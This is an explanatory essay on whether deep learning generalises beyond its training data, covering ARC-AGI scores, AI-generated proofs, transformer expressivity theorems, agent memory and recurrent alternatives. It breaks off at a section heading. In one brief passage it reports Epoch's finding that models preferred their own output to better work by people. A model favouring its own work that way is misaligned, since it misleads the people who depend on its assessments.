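*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in detail a top-ranked system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model each write a program that turns the example inputs into the example outputs, run it and correct it. Another agent inspects their solutions and revises the final grids. Much of the effort went into fitting the model into memory. Its 176 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes in the usual format, but the four chips hold only 96 gigabytes in total, so the system removes some of the model's components and stores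 most of the rest at three bits per weight. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices combined rather than to any single one.

In January 2026, the benchmark's makers, Chollet and colleagues, wrote that reaching the target accuracy had become a matter of engineering, but that reaching it efficiently still needed fundamental science and new ideas. Within a year, four teams reached the target without exceeding the efficiency limit, and the work Frieder describes is engineering.

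The stronger defence of the interpolation argument is that the hidden puzzles were not so new. Chollet and colleagues warn that a model can overfit even a secret test if the public puzzles resemble the secret ones closely enough. While testing Gemini 3, they gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, and its reasoning referred to the numbers by the correct ARC colour names. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. They can't say how much this helped, and it doesn't mean the model had seen the answers. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, but rules made of unfamiliar parts must be rare for a model trained on a thousand public puzzles and any number of synthetic ones.

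So the scores are evidence against the claim that deep learning can't handle new rules, but they don't show whether it can handle rules built from new concepts. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is designing its next test, ARC-AGI-4, around problems that require new ideas.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, AI solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. An open problem has no solution in the training data, and a computer can check each step of a proof, so neither memorisation nor lenient marking can explain these successes.

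The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values. Every constraint links two variables, and each value of one permits exactly one value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, finding it is easy, because choosing one variable's value fixes its neighbours' values and then theirs. This method can fail when the best assignment satisfies only nearly all of the constraints. Khot conjectured that for any small fraction ε, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where none satisfies more than ε. NP-hard means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

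The conjecture matters because it sets the limits of many practical methods. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse* (2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

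The next month brought AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called it the year's most important result in the field "for now".

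According to Faisal, in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to a number x never differs from a simple estimate by much more than the square root of x. Because a mathematician was involved throughout, this proof is less direct evidence of what a model can do alone than the other two.

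In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly on puzzle games that people find easy, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory. The harness, the software that connected the model to the games, largely caused the low scores, so they reveal little about the model's limits.

### What "similar" could mean for a new proof

A critic who calls these proofs interpolation needs to say in what sense they are similar to the training data. Sharing individual steps with it isn't enough, because every proof consists of standard moves such as substituting, splitting into cases and applying a known theorem. By that measure no proof would be new, including those by people.

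Search is a more serious explanation. Faisal reports ARC Prize's view that frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. But the search can't be literally exhaustive. If a proof takes 200 steps and each offers ten plausible moves, there are 10²⁰⁰ paths, and no computer can try more than a tiny fraction of them. The model has to judge which paths are promising at points no earlier proof has reached. That judgement comes from training, so it has to generalise a long way even if every move is familiar.

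Researchers can partly measure which training documents a model draws on. An influence function estimates how much a model's answer would change if one training document had more weight, by comparing gradients much as the tangent kernel does. Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the technique to two language models and five million training documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical questions, they usually didn't, but showed how to solve problems of the same type, for example with a formula or code.

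By this measure, a document is similar to a question if it demonstrates a method that the question needs. The finding fits both Hsu's suggestion that a large network's kernel can compare things at an abstract level and the theorem's description of answers as sums over training examples. Nobody has published such an analysis of the 2026 proofs. The interpolation argument would be much stronger if one showed that the model had drawn on a few papers with nearly the same construction. If the influence were instead spread over thousands of documents about general technique, "interpolation" would also describe what a well-read mathematician does.

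Until then the best available measure is expert opinion, and on the Unique Games Conjecture Moshkovitz's opinion goes against the critics. It is one person's view of one proof, but she knew what people had already tried, so she was well placed to recognise a variation on an existing idea. A critic who accepts that kind of evidence must give up the claim that systems trained by gradient descent can't produce a new idea. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had written that machines capable of efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still science fiction. They could reply that the proofs took a great deal of computation, which is an objection about efficiency, or that a new construction is not a new paradigm, which requires a definition of "paradigm" fixed before the next result comes in.

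No single result could refute Chollet's broader version of the critique. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This is a fair definition, but until that point critics can respond to any success by proposing another test. *ARC Prize 2025* makes a claim that is easier to check, which is that AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a field if their training data cover it well and the answers can be verified. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. If the critics are right, progress should be much slower where either condition is missing.

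### Research tasks and freelance work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

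The kinds of mistake are more informative than the averages. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Someone who thinks deep learning interpolates would have predicted the reuse of ideas. The other mistakes seem to result more from missing feedback. A model that can't tell good research from bad has no reason to abandon a first attempt, whereas in mathematics it has to try again when a proof fails. This would explain how the same generation of models could find a new construction for a famous conjecture and recycle old ideas in an ordinary report.

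Missing feedback does not seem to be a permanent barrier, though, because AI agents have improved at freelance work, where clients want a video, a building plan or a game and no program can check whether the result is good. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 240 projects that people had completed for pay, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

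A sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to explain if these systems improve only where a computer can mark the answers. It is easier to explain by the other condition, that the training data covers the task. The internet holds vast numbers of videos, floor plans and games, and most commissions resemble earlier ones, so a system that interpolates well could complete many of them. Epoch's research tasks require a system to decide what is worth noticing in new data, and the public record contains many finished reports but few accounts of how their writers decided what to leave out. More training on that kind of decision would test the explanation. If the models then chose findings well in fields they had not practised on, coverage of the subject matter could not be the reason.

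## Is a transformer run in a loop already a dynamical system?

An agent that completes a freelance project runs its network thousands of times in a loop. Critics who say that a feedforward network lacks dynamics have a good case if they mean a single pass, which has a computational limit that training can't remove, but a much weaker one if they mean the whole loop.

### What one pass can compute

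One pass through a transformer has a fixed number of steps, however long the prompt is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by comparing transformers with circuits.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve for inputs of every length n, when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n and the longest path from input to output, called the depth, doesn't grow at all. A threshold gate takes any number of on-or-off inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are on, much as an artificial neuron does. The arithmetic inside each transformer layer fits into a circuit of constant depth, so a fixed number of layers does too. The proof assumes that each number in the network has on the order of log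 n bits, which is enough to specify any position in the prompt.

Shallow circuits can do more than one might expect. Suppose a text describes someone flipping a light switch many times, and the question is whether the light ends up on. One layer of gates can check whether there was at least one flip, at least two, and so on, and a second layer can use the results to work out whether the total is odd.

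Counting no longer works when the order of events matters. Swapping the first two of the cups A, B, C and then the last two gives B, C, A, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Shallow circuits can still follow the swaps with three cups. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses the version with five cups, which have only 120 possible arrangements. A person can follow them by remembering the current arrangement and updating it after each swap, but nobody knows a circuit of fixed depth that works for every number of swaps.

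Tracking five cups is complete for NC1, a class whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of n. If TC0 circuits could do it, they could solve everything in NC1. Most researchers think they can't, but this is unproven, and the limit on transformers depends on it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey from August, notes that no one had ruled out the possibility that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

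Swapping cups is a toy task, but several practical ones contain it. Merrill and colleagues show that an exact solver for any of these could also track the cups:

- following a chess game from a list of the squares each piece leaves and enters
- working out what a computer program does
- keeping track of who owns what in a long story

The limit is less severe than it sounds because a network can combine swaps in pairs. One layer combines swaps 1 and 2 into one rearrangement and swaps 3 and 4 into another, the next layer combines those two, and the process repeats. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that transformers learn this method. They trained models on the task, then replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from another run and watched how the answer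 changed. The stretch of text that influenced the answer doubled from layer to layer, as expected if the model combines swaps in pairs. Some models first worked out whether the rearrangement was odd or even, which rules out half the arrangements. This variant was less reliable on long sequences. The researchers found no evidence that any model went through the swaps one at a time.

A network with GPT-3's 96 layers could in principle track far more swaps this way than any prompt contains. The theorem only rules out a fixed network that tracks swaps correctly at every length. For some other problems, such as working out what follows from a long list of if-then rules, nobody knows a comparable way to combine steps, so a fixed number of layers may be too few even for much shorter inputs.

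An architecture with more sequential steps would avoid the limit but be slower to train. Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text partly because the network processes all the positions in a passage at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. Merrill and colleagues proved this for state-space models such as Mamba, which are recurrent in form but update their state by a rule simple enough to compute in parallel. In their experiments, an ordinary one-layer recurrent network learned to track rearrangements of five objects, while transformers and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences. A recurrent design therefore doesn't guarantee the ability that critics want from it.

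### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one pass. In each pass, it reads the latest arrangement, applies one swap and writes the result. A thousand swaps then take about a thousand small steps, each of which a shallow network can easily do.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved limits on what a transformer can compute when it writes t tokens before answering a prompt of n tokens. It can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in t steps. It can't solve any problem that requires much more than t² + n² steps.

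| Tokens written before the answer | Example for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to n | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including tracking swaps |
| In proportion to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

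With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can run any program.

The proof uses the written text as the computer's memory. A Turing machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. In the transformer's version, each token records the symbol the machine has just written and the direction in which it moved. The difficulty is that no token stores the symbol in the cell the machine has now reached. Attention can recover it in three stages:

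1. Add up all the past moves to find the current cell.
2. Find the most recent step at which the machine was in that cell.
3. Read the symbol it wrote there.

A few layers are enough for all three. The construction assumes idealised attention, in which each head averages equally over its highest-scoring tokens, and a small change to how the network rescales its activity. More importantly, the proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them. The small models that failed to combine two familiar letter operations did so despite writing chains of thought.

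Merrill and Sabharwal thought that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes was probably impractical. Chains of thought have since become very long. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each of the proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 took 1 million to 20 million tokens. For a problem stated in 1,000 tokens, that is at least the square of the prompt's length.

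### The agent loop as a state and an update

An agent built on a language model has both parts of a dynamical system, a state and an update rule:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t))

The state s(t) is everything the harness keeps after turn t, such as the record of observations and actions, the model's reasoning and any saved files. The input u(t) is what arrives from outside, such as the next frame of a game or the output of a program. The update F adds the input to the record, runs the model until it chooses an action, saves the new text, and condenses or drops old text when the record gets too long. The action changes the world, which affects the next input, so the agent and its surroundings influence each other, as the governor and the steam engine do. The software usually picks tokens by a weighted random draw, so F gives probabilities for the next state rather than a single next state.

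The loop can also settle down, as a pendulum does. If the software always picks the most probable token, receives no new input and keeps only a fixed amount of recent text, it has a finite number of possible states. It must therefore eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same sequence forever. Early language models often did this, writing the same sentence over and over.

Meeting the definition of a dynamical system doesn't make the loop much like a brain, since a pendulum meets it too. One difference is that the strengths of a brain's connections change with experience, so they are part of its state. The loop's equivalent is the model's weights, which are part of F and stay the same.

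The feedback is also much narrower than in an ordinary recurrent network, which feeds back its whole pattern of activity at every step. When a transformer processes a new token, each layer can draw on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so a result that layer 30 reached for an earlier token is available only from layer 31 upwards. Information can get from the top of the network back to the bottom only through the token the software picks. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

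Nothing in the loop changes between calls to the model, either, so a user can pause it for a month and resume exactly where it stopped. A brain keeps changing while it waits, and so does the world it has to act in. The loop also doesn't build or repair its own parts, so it can't be an agent in the organisational sense.

### What a better memory did in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games are a rare chance to measure how much an agent's state matters, because the same models have played them with different memory setups. In these turn-based games, the player has to discover the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The model receives only a text version of each frame and the level number. According to ARC Prize, people can solve all the games.

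GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, and OpenAI checked the logs to find out why. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and discoveries behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

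In July 2026 OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, retained reasoning and compaction (summarising old messages instead of deleting them). The model's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this with the record 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set. The comparison is doubtful because the harnesses differed and the public games may be easier. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, while its official score was 7.8%.

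ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness without tools so that a model's weaknesses would show and no company would gain from custom software. OpenAI replied, in effect, that this tested its model in a setup nobody uses. Chollet agreed that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. It tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games. Chollet and colleagues had explained that the semi-private tasks in earlier versions of ARC were unpublished but could have leaked, because companies' servers had processed them during testing. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

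| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap is just as clear at equal effort. More reasoning on each turn raised the score a great deal when the model kept only its notes, but made almost no difference when its earlier reasoning was preserved. The extra reasoning seems to have partly made up for the missing memory, perhaps by letting the model rediscover what it had known a turn earlier. The model also needed fewer actions when its reasoning was preserved.

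The gap in ability may be smaller than the gap in scores, because the scoring squares the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the player's. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. Astra could therefore have lost some of its points by wasting actions rather than by failing to solve levels.

Each comparison uses the same weights and games, so the difference must come from what the harness carries forward. This is good evidence that state matters, but weaker evidence about which kind of state matters. Both tests used preserved reasoning and compaction together, and neither organisation gives a separate score for each. ARC Prize also describes the preserved reasoning as opaque, so outsiders can't examine what helped.

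Training may also explain some of the drop. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long histories condensed, so a harness that discards the reasoning puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A fairer test would train two copies of a model, one with retained reasoning and one without, and run each in the harness it was trained for.

Both harnesses are loops with a state, so the experiment compares a poorer memory with a richer one rather than a static system with a dynamic one. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that an agent made from a feedforward network can't use ongoing dynamics. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game's behaviour into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan ahead.

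### Whether recurrence has to be there in training

Chaubard, in *(Train Time) Recurrence as a necessary condition for General Intelligence*, accepts that a language model in a loop can run any program, but objects that the loop exists only when people use the model. During ordinary training, the model learns to predict each token of a correct text from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. It never has to continue from its own output, and somebody has to supply every intermediate step. Chaubard concludes that such a model can learn only methods that people already know how to write out.

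Chaubard imagines a world where people know only bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order. For 1,000 items it can take 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, takes fewer than 10,000. Chaubard argues that a model trained on worked examples of bubble sort would never arrive at merge sort, however long it ran. He proposes letting a network loop any number of times during training, on its internal activity instead of on text.

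This is an accurate description of pretraining, but reinforcement learning on chains of thought works differently. The model writes its own chain, and a program checks only the final answer. In the simplest version, each weight w then changes by

Δw = η × (R − b) × Σₜ ∂ log p(tokenₜ)/∂w

where η is the step size, R is the reward and b is the average reward over many attempts. Suppose 10 attempts out of 1,000 are right, with a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average is 0.01, so training pushes up the probability of every token in a successful chain with a strength of 0.99, and pushes down the tokens in a failed one with a strength of 0.01. Nobody supplies the intermediate steps, and the model learns from continuing its own output. The recurrence is therefore present during training, although it passes through tokens.

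Chaubard anticipates this reply but doubts it helps, because the model still starts from methods it learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes. Training will find something like merge sort if it appears in one attempt in a thousand, but not if it appears in only one in a trillion.

But the model could reach merge sort through a series of small improvements. Splitting the list once, bubble-sorting each half and merging them takes about 250,500 comparisons, roughly half the original number. If shorter solutions earn more reward, training can reinforce that change first, then further splitting of the halves. Whether a model can reach an unknown method this way depends on the problem, so Chaubard's "never" is too strong as a general claim.

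Results from autumn 2026 are more direct evidence against it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's AI-generated proofs include a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, with fewer operations than the standard algorithm. For N numbers, the standard algorithm takes on the order of N log N operations, which nobody had improved on since the 1960s. The new method takes close to N times the square root of log N. This is a real instance of Chaubard's thought experiment, since every method people had written down was slower.

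Outsiders can't check how much reinforcement learning on text contributed. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI released hundreds of results in October but included the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of them.

The objection is still partly right. A chain with a million tokens receives a single reward, so the model gets very little information about which step helped, whereas backpropagation through a recurrent network computes a gradient for every step. Reinforcement learning also needs some way to score the answer, and chains of text may suit a proof better than a problem that people solve by picturing it. These are reasons to expect training on internal loops to be more efficient for some tasks, but they don't show that such loops are necessary. Engineers are building looped architectures to test whether they are more efficient.

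### Byrnes's doubts about transformers

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised related doubts in 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared. He thought that people understand things by searching for combinations of mental models that fit together, and that a transformer's layers imitate the first moments of this search. A person who is stuck can keep searching past the point where a transformer would run out of layers. Byrnes also suspected that a transformer could not get more than a step or two beyond the concepts in its training data. Inventing a new device might take an engineer 500 insights, most of which depend on earlier ones. He expected that a transformer would have to store each insight in its weights before building on it.

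Byrnes stated these views with very little confidence, and added in 2023 that readers should not assume he still held them. When a reader pointed out that GPT-3 did better if it talked a problem through, he replied that rereading a written idea might use up so many layers that too few were left to develop it further.

That worry was reasonable for GPT-3, which had no training in long reasoning. Later models do build on what they have written over chains of a million tokens or more, and some of their proofs use constructions that experts had not seen before. The number of layers still limits how much a model can compute per token, but the model can deliberate longer by writing more tokens. Byrnes had allowed for something like this when he said that recurrence might make a difference. His point about weights has held up better, because nothing Astra discovers in a game becomes a lasting part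 of the model.

### Weights that stay frozen

When OpenAI described the memory of its deployed agents in July 2026, it listed retained reasoning, conversation history and summaries. All of these are part of the state, and none changes the weights. Developers can make the weights part of the state too. If θ stands for the weights, the loop becomes

(s, θ)(t+1) = F(s(t), θ(t), u(t))

The test-time training in several ARC contest entries is a temporary form of this, because the system discards the changes to θ after each puzzle. Continual learning would keep the changes, so the system would accumulate skill over months of use, as a person does.

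The main technical obstacle is that new learning can damage old learning. Suppose a model with two weights, prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has learned to predict 3 for the input (1, 0), with weights of 3 and 0. It now has to learn to predict 5 for (1, 1). Its current prediction is 3, so gradient descent raises both weights equally until they are 4 and 1. The new prediction is right, but the old input now gives 4. Weights of 3 and 2 would have fit both examples, but training on the new example alone doesn't favor them, because 4 and 1 fit that example equally well.

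The tangent kernel predicts when this happens. In this model the kernel between two inputs is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which is 1 for the old and new inputs, so changing one answer changes the other. If the new input had been (0, 1), the kernel would have been zero and the old answer would not have changed. In a large network, almost every input has a nonzero kernel with many others. Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, penalising large changes, or putting the new learning into a small set of extra weights, but each method has drawbacks. For example, replaying old examples takes extra computation, and a penalty that protects old knowledge also slows new learning.

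Letting a model keep learning after release also poses practical obstacles. If it learned separately from each user, the company would have to store a different set of weights for each one. Safety tests before release would be less informative, because the model would keep changing after it was tested.

Keeping the weights frozen and relying on text avoids these problems, and in the ARC games it was enough for nearly perfect scores. But those games are short, and their rules are easy to state. A window of 175,000 tokens holds about 130,000 words, roughly a long novel. An agent that worked in one office for a year, like the apprentices Mumford proposes, would produce and receive far more text than that, so its harness would have to condense most of the year into summaries. Some of what an experienced employee learns, such as how a particular client reacts to bad news, is also hard to put into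 words. The harness can save everything in files, but the agent has to identify a file as relevant and search for it, whereas knowledge in the weights can influence an answer without any search.

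## Recurrent and continuous-time networks proposed as alternatives

A language model run in a loop keeps its state in text, which is slow to write and holds few bits per token. Several research groups have instead built networks whose internal activity changes over time by itself. Nearly all of them have had to deal with the slow training of recurrent networks, the problem that made transformers dominant.

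### Why transformers displaced recurrent networks

Suppose a training passage has 4,096 tokens. A recurrent network can't compute its state at the second token until it has finished the first, so it needs 4,096 sequential steps. A transformer has the whole passage from the start during training, and each layer processes all 4,096 positions at once, so an 80-layer transformer needs about 80 sequential steps. A graphics chip can do thousands of multiplications at once, but most of that capacity is wasted if it has to process the tokens one at a time.

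Recurrent networks also have trouble learning connections between distant tokens. To learn that token 1 matters at token 1,000, training must pass a gradient back through about 1,000 updates. If each update multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 10⁻⁴⁶ of its original size, and at 1.1 it grows by a factor of about 10⁴¹. Older designs such as the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that protect its memory, reduce this problem but still process tokens in order, whereas attention connects any two tokens directly.

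Transformers may have displaced recurrent networks because they could learn from far more text for the same money, even if a recurrent network would have learned more from each word. Their success is therefore weak evidence about which design is better suited to intelligence.

### Recurrence from token to token

State-space models avoid most of this waiting. In a simplified version, each number h in the state follows

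h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t)

where a(t) and b(t) depend on the current token. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, a(t) is between 0 and 1 and determines how much of the old value survives. Two updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

h(2) = a(2)a(1) × h(0) + a(2)b(1) + b(2)

A chip can therefore merge the updates in pairs, then repeatedly merge the results in pairs, combining 4,096 updates in 12 rounds. An ordinary recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, which generally prevents this merging.

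The same simplicity explains why Merrill and colleagues could prove that Mamba shares the transformer's limit on tracking swapped cups. Each number in Mamba's state has its own multiplier, so the final state is made of sums and products of ordinary numbers, which constant-depth circuits can compute even for long lists. Tracking swaps requires the numbers in the state to trade places, so the update has to mix them.

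Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small change lets DeltaNet, a related model, swap two numbers in its state. DeltaNet multiplies its state by a matrix I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the state unchanged, k is a direction that depends on the token, and β normally stays between 0 and 1. The change allows β to go up to 2. When β is 2 and k is (0.71, −0.71), the matrix turns (3, 8) into (8, 3). DeltaNet still trains in parallel, so the limit comes from the kind of update the common versions use, not from parallel training itself.

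A fixed-size state also limits how much a model can remember. A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, while a state-space model has to fit a whole phone book into the same amount of memory as a single sentence. In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA compared models with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space model matched the transformer on many tasks but was worse at copying from its prompt. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tests.

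Hybrids have since reached hundreds of billions of parameters. AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large has 398 billion and MiniMax-01 has 456 billion. MiniMax, the developer of MiniMax-01, went back to full attention for its next main model, M2, after finding that its more efficient attention did worse on multi-step reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain state-space layers.

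### Continuous time

Many deep networks, including transformers, compute each layer's output as the old activity plus a correction, h + f(h). A computer approximates a differential equation in the same way, by taking a small step in the direction the equation gives. In 2018, Ricky Chen and colleagues let the steps become infinitely small and replaced the stack of layers with

dh/dt = f(h, t)

In a neural differential equation, a neural network computes how fast the hidden state changes, and a numerical solver uses that rate to follow the state from input to output, taking more steps where the path bends sharply. On handwritten digits, this model had an error rate of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for an ordinary network with almost three times as many parameters. The design suits measurements that arrive at irregular times, such as a patient's blood tests, because the model can run its equation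 for exactly the time between two readings.

Smooth paths also limit what a model can compute, because two paths can't pass through the same point at the same moment. A model whose state is a single number therefore can't send 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, which an ordinary network does by multiplying by −1. Adding a second dimension to the state solves the problem, because the paths can then go around each other.

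The largest learned differential equations are in image generators, some of which have more than ten billion parameters. Many of these generators turn random noise into a picture by solving such an equation. The process stops when the picture is finished and has no environment to respond to, so it is far from the continuous interaction that critics of feedforward networks have in mind.

Liquid networks, which Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and colleagues introduced in 2020, are closer to it. They resemble Beer's circle-catching controller, except that a neuron's inputs also change how quickly it responds. The state x of a neuron follows

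dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A

where τ and A are constants and f is the output of a small network that reads the neuron's inputs and state. If τ is 1 second and f is 0, x decays toward zero and covers 63% of the distance in 1 second. If f jumps to 4, x heads for 0.8 × A and covers the same share of the distance in 0.2 seconds.

The evidence for liquid networks comes mainly from small control tasks. In 2020, a network of this family with only 19 neurons kept a car in its lane, using features that an ordinary image network extracted from camera images. In 2023, drones with liquid networks were trained on recordings made in a summer forest to fly to a target. They then found it in other seasons and surroundings more reliably than drones with other kinds of recurrent network. Because all the networks had the same training data, the drone test comes close to the comparison that the dynamical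 critics need, but it covers only one narrow skill.

Hasani and colleagues also founded Liquid AI to build larger models. Its LFM2 language models of 2025 contain no differential equations. In several of the model sizes, ten of the 16 layers are short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it, and the other six use attention. Liquid AI found this design by searching for models that run fast and perform well on phones and laptops. The company had the most reason to use the original equations and chose another design, though this doesn't show that the equations would fail at that scale.

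### Timing as representation

The Continuous Thought Machine, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI published in 2025, borrows another idea from the brain. Despite its name, it runs in separate steps, called ticks. Each neuron has its own small network, which computes the neuron's next output from its recent inputs. The machine measures how closely each pair of neurons is synchronized by multiplying their outputs at every tick and adding up the products.

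Suppose that over four ticks neuron A outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, neuron B does the same, and neuron C outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. The sum for A and B is 2, and the sum for A and C is 0. B and C have the same average activity and differ only in timing. A thousand neurons form about 500,000 pairs, and the machine uses these sums to produce its answer and to choose which part of an image to attend to next.

Sakana AI reported that the machine traced routes through mazes much better than LSTMs with a similar number of parameters. It also learned to tell whether a long row of values contained an odd or even number of negatives, which the LSTMs mostly failed to do. On ImageNet it classified about 72% of photographs correctly, while ResNet-50, a standard feedforward network from 2015, gets about 76%. These results suggest that timing helps with problems that take many dependent steps and adds little to image recognition.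 The published machines are small, and no leading developer has reported using the design.

### Settling to a fixed point

A recurrent process can also give its answer by coming to rest. In the deep equilibrium models that Shaojie Bai and colleagues introduced in 2019, a single block of layers, f, replaces the whole stack, and a solver looks for a state z that the block leaves unchanged:

z = f(z, x)

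A simple example is the block f(z, x) = a × z + x, with a weight a of 0.5 and an input x of 1. Applying it repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on toward 2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and also approaches 2, so 2 is an attractor. If a were 1.1, the values would grow without limit. Designers therefore have to keep the block from amplifying its own output.

Training requires calculating how the resting state changes when the weight changes. Here the resting state is x/(1 − a), and its slope with respect to a is x/(1 − a)², which is 4. The implicit function theorem, a result from calculus, gives this slope from the resting state alone, so the computer doesn't have to store the steps that led there. Bai and colleagues cut the memory needed for training by up to 88% while roughly matching transformers of similar size at predicting text, but their models ran more slowly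 because the solver needs many steps. Another method requires less computation because it uses only the slope of the last step. In the example this gives 2 instead of 4, because it ignores how a affected all the earlier steps.

The equilibrium language models of 2019 had fewer than 200 million parameters, and no frontier developer is known to use the method. But interest in it has revived. *Solve the Loop* (2026), for example, applies it to language modelling. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes two other recent designs, one that stops computing once its state settles and one whose attractors are meant to be the solutions to a puzzle.

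### Two small recursive solvers

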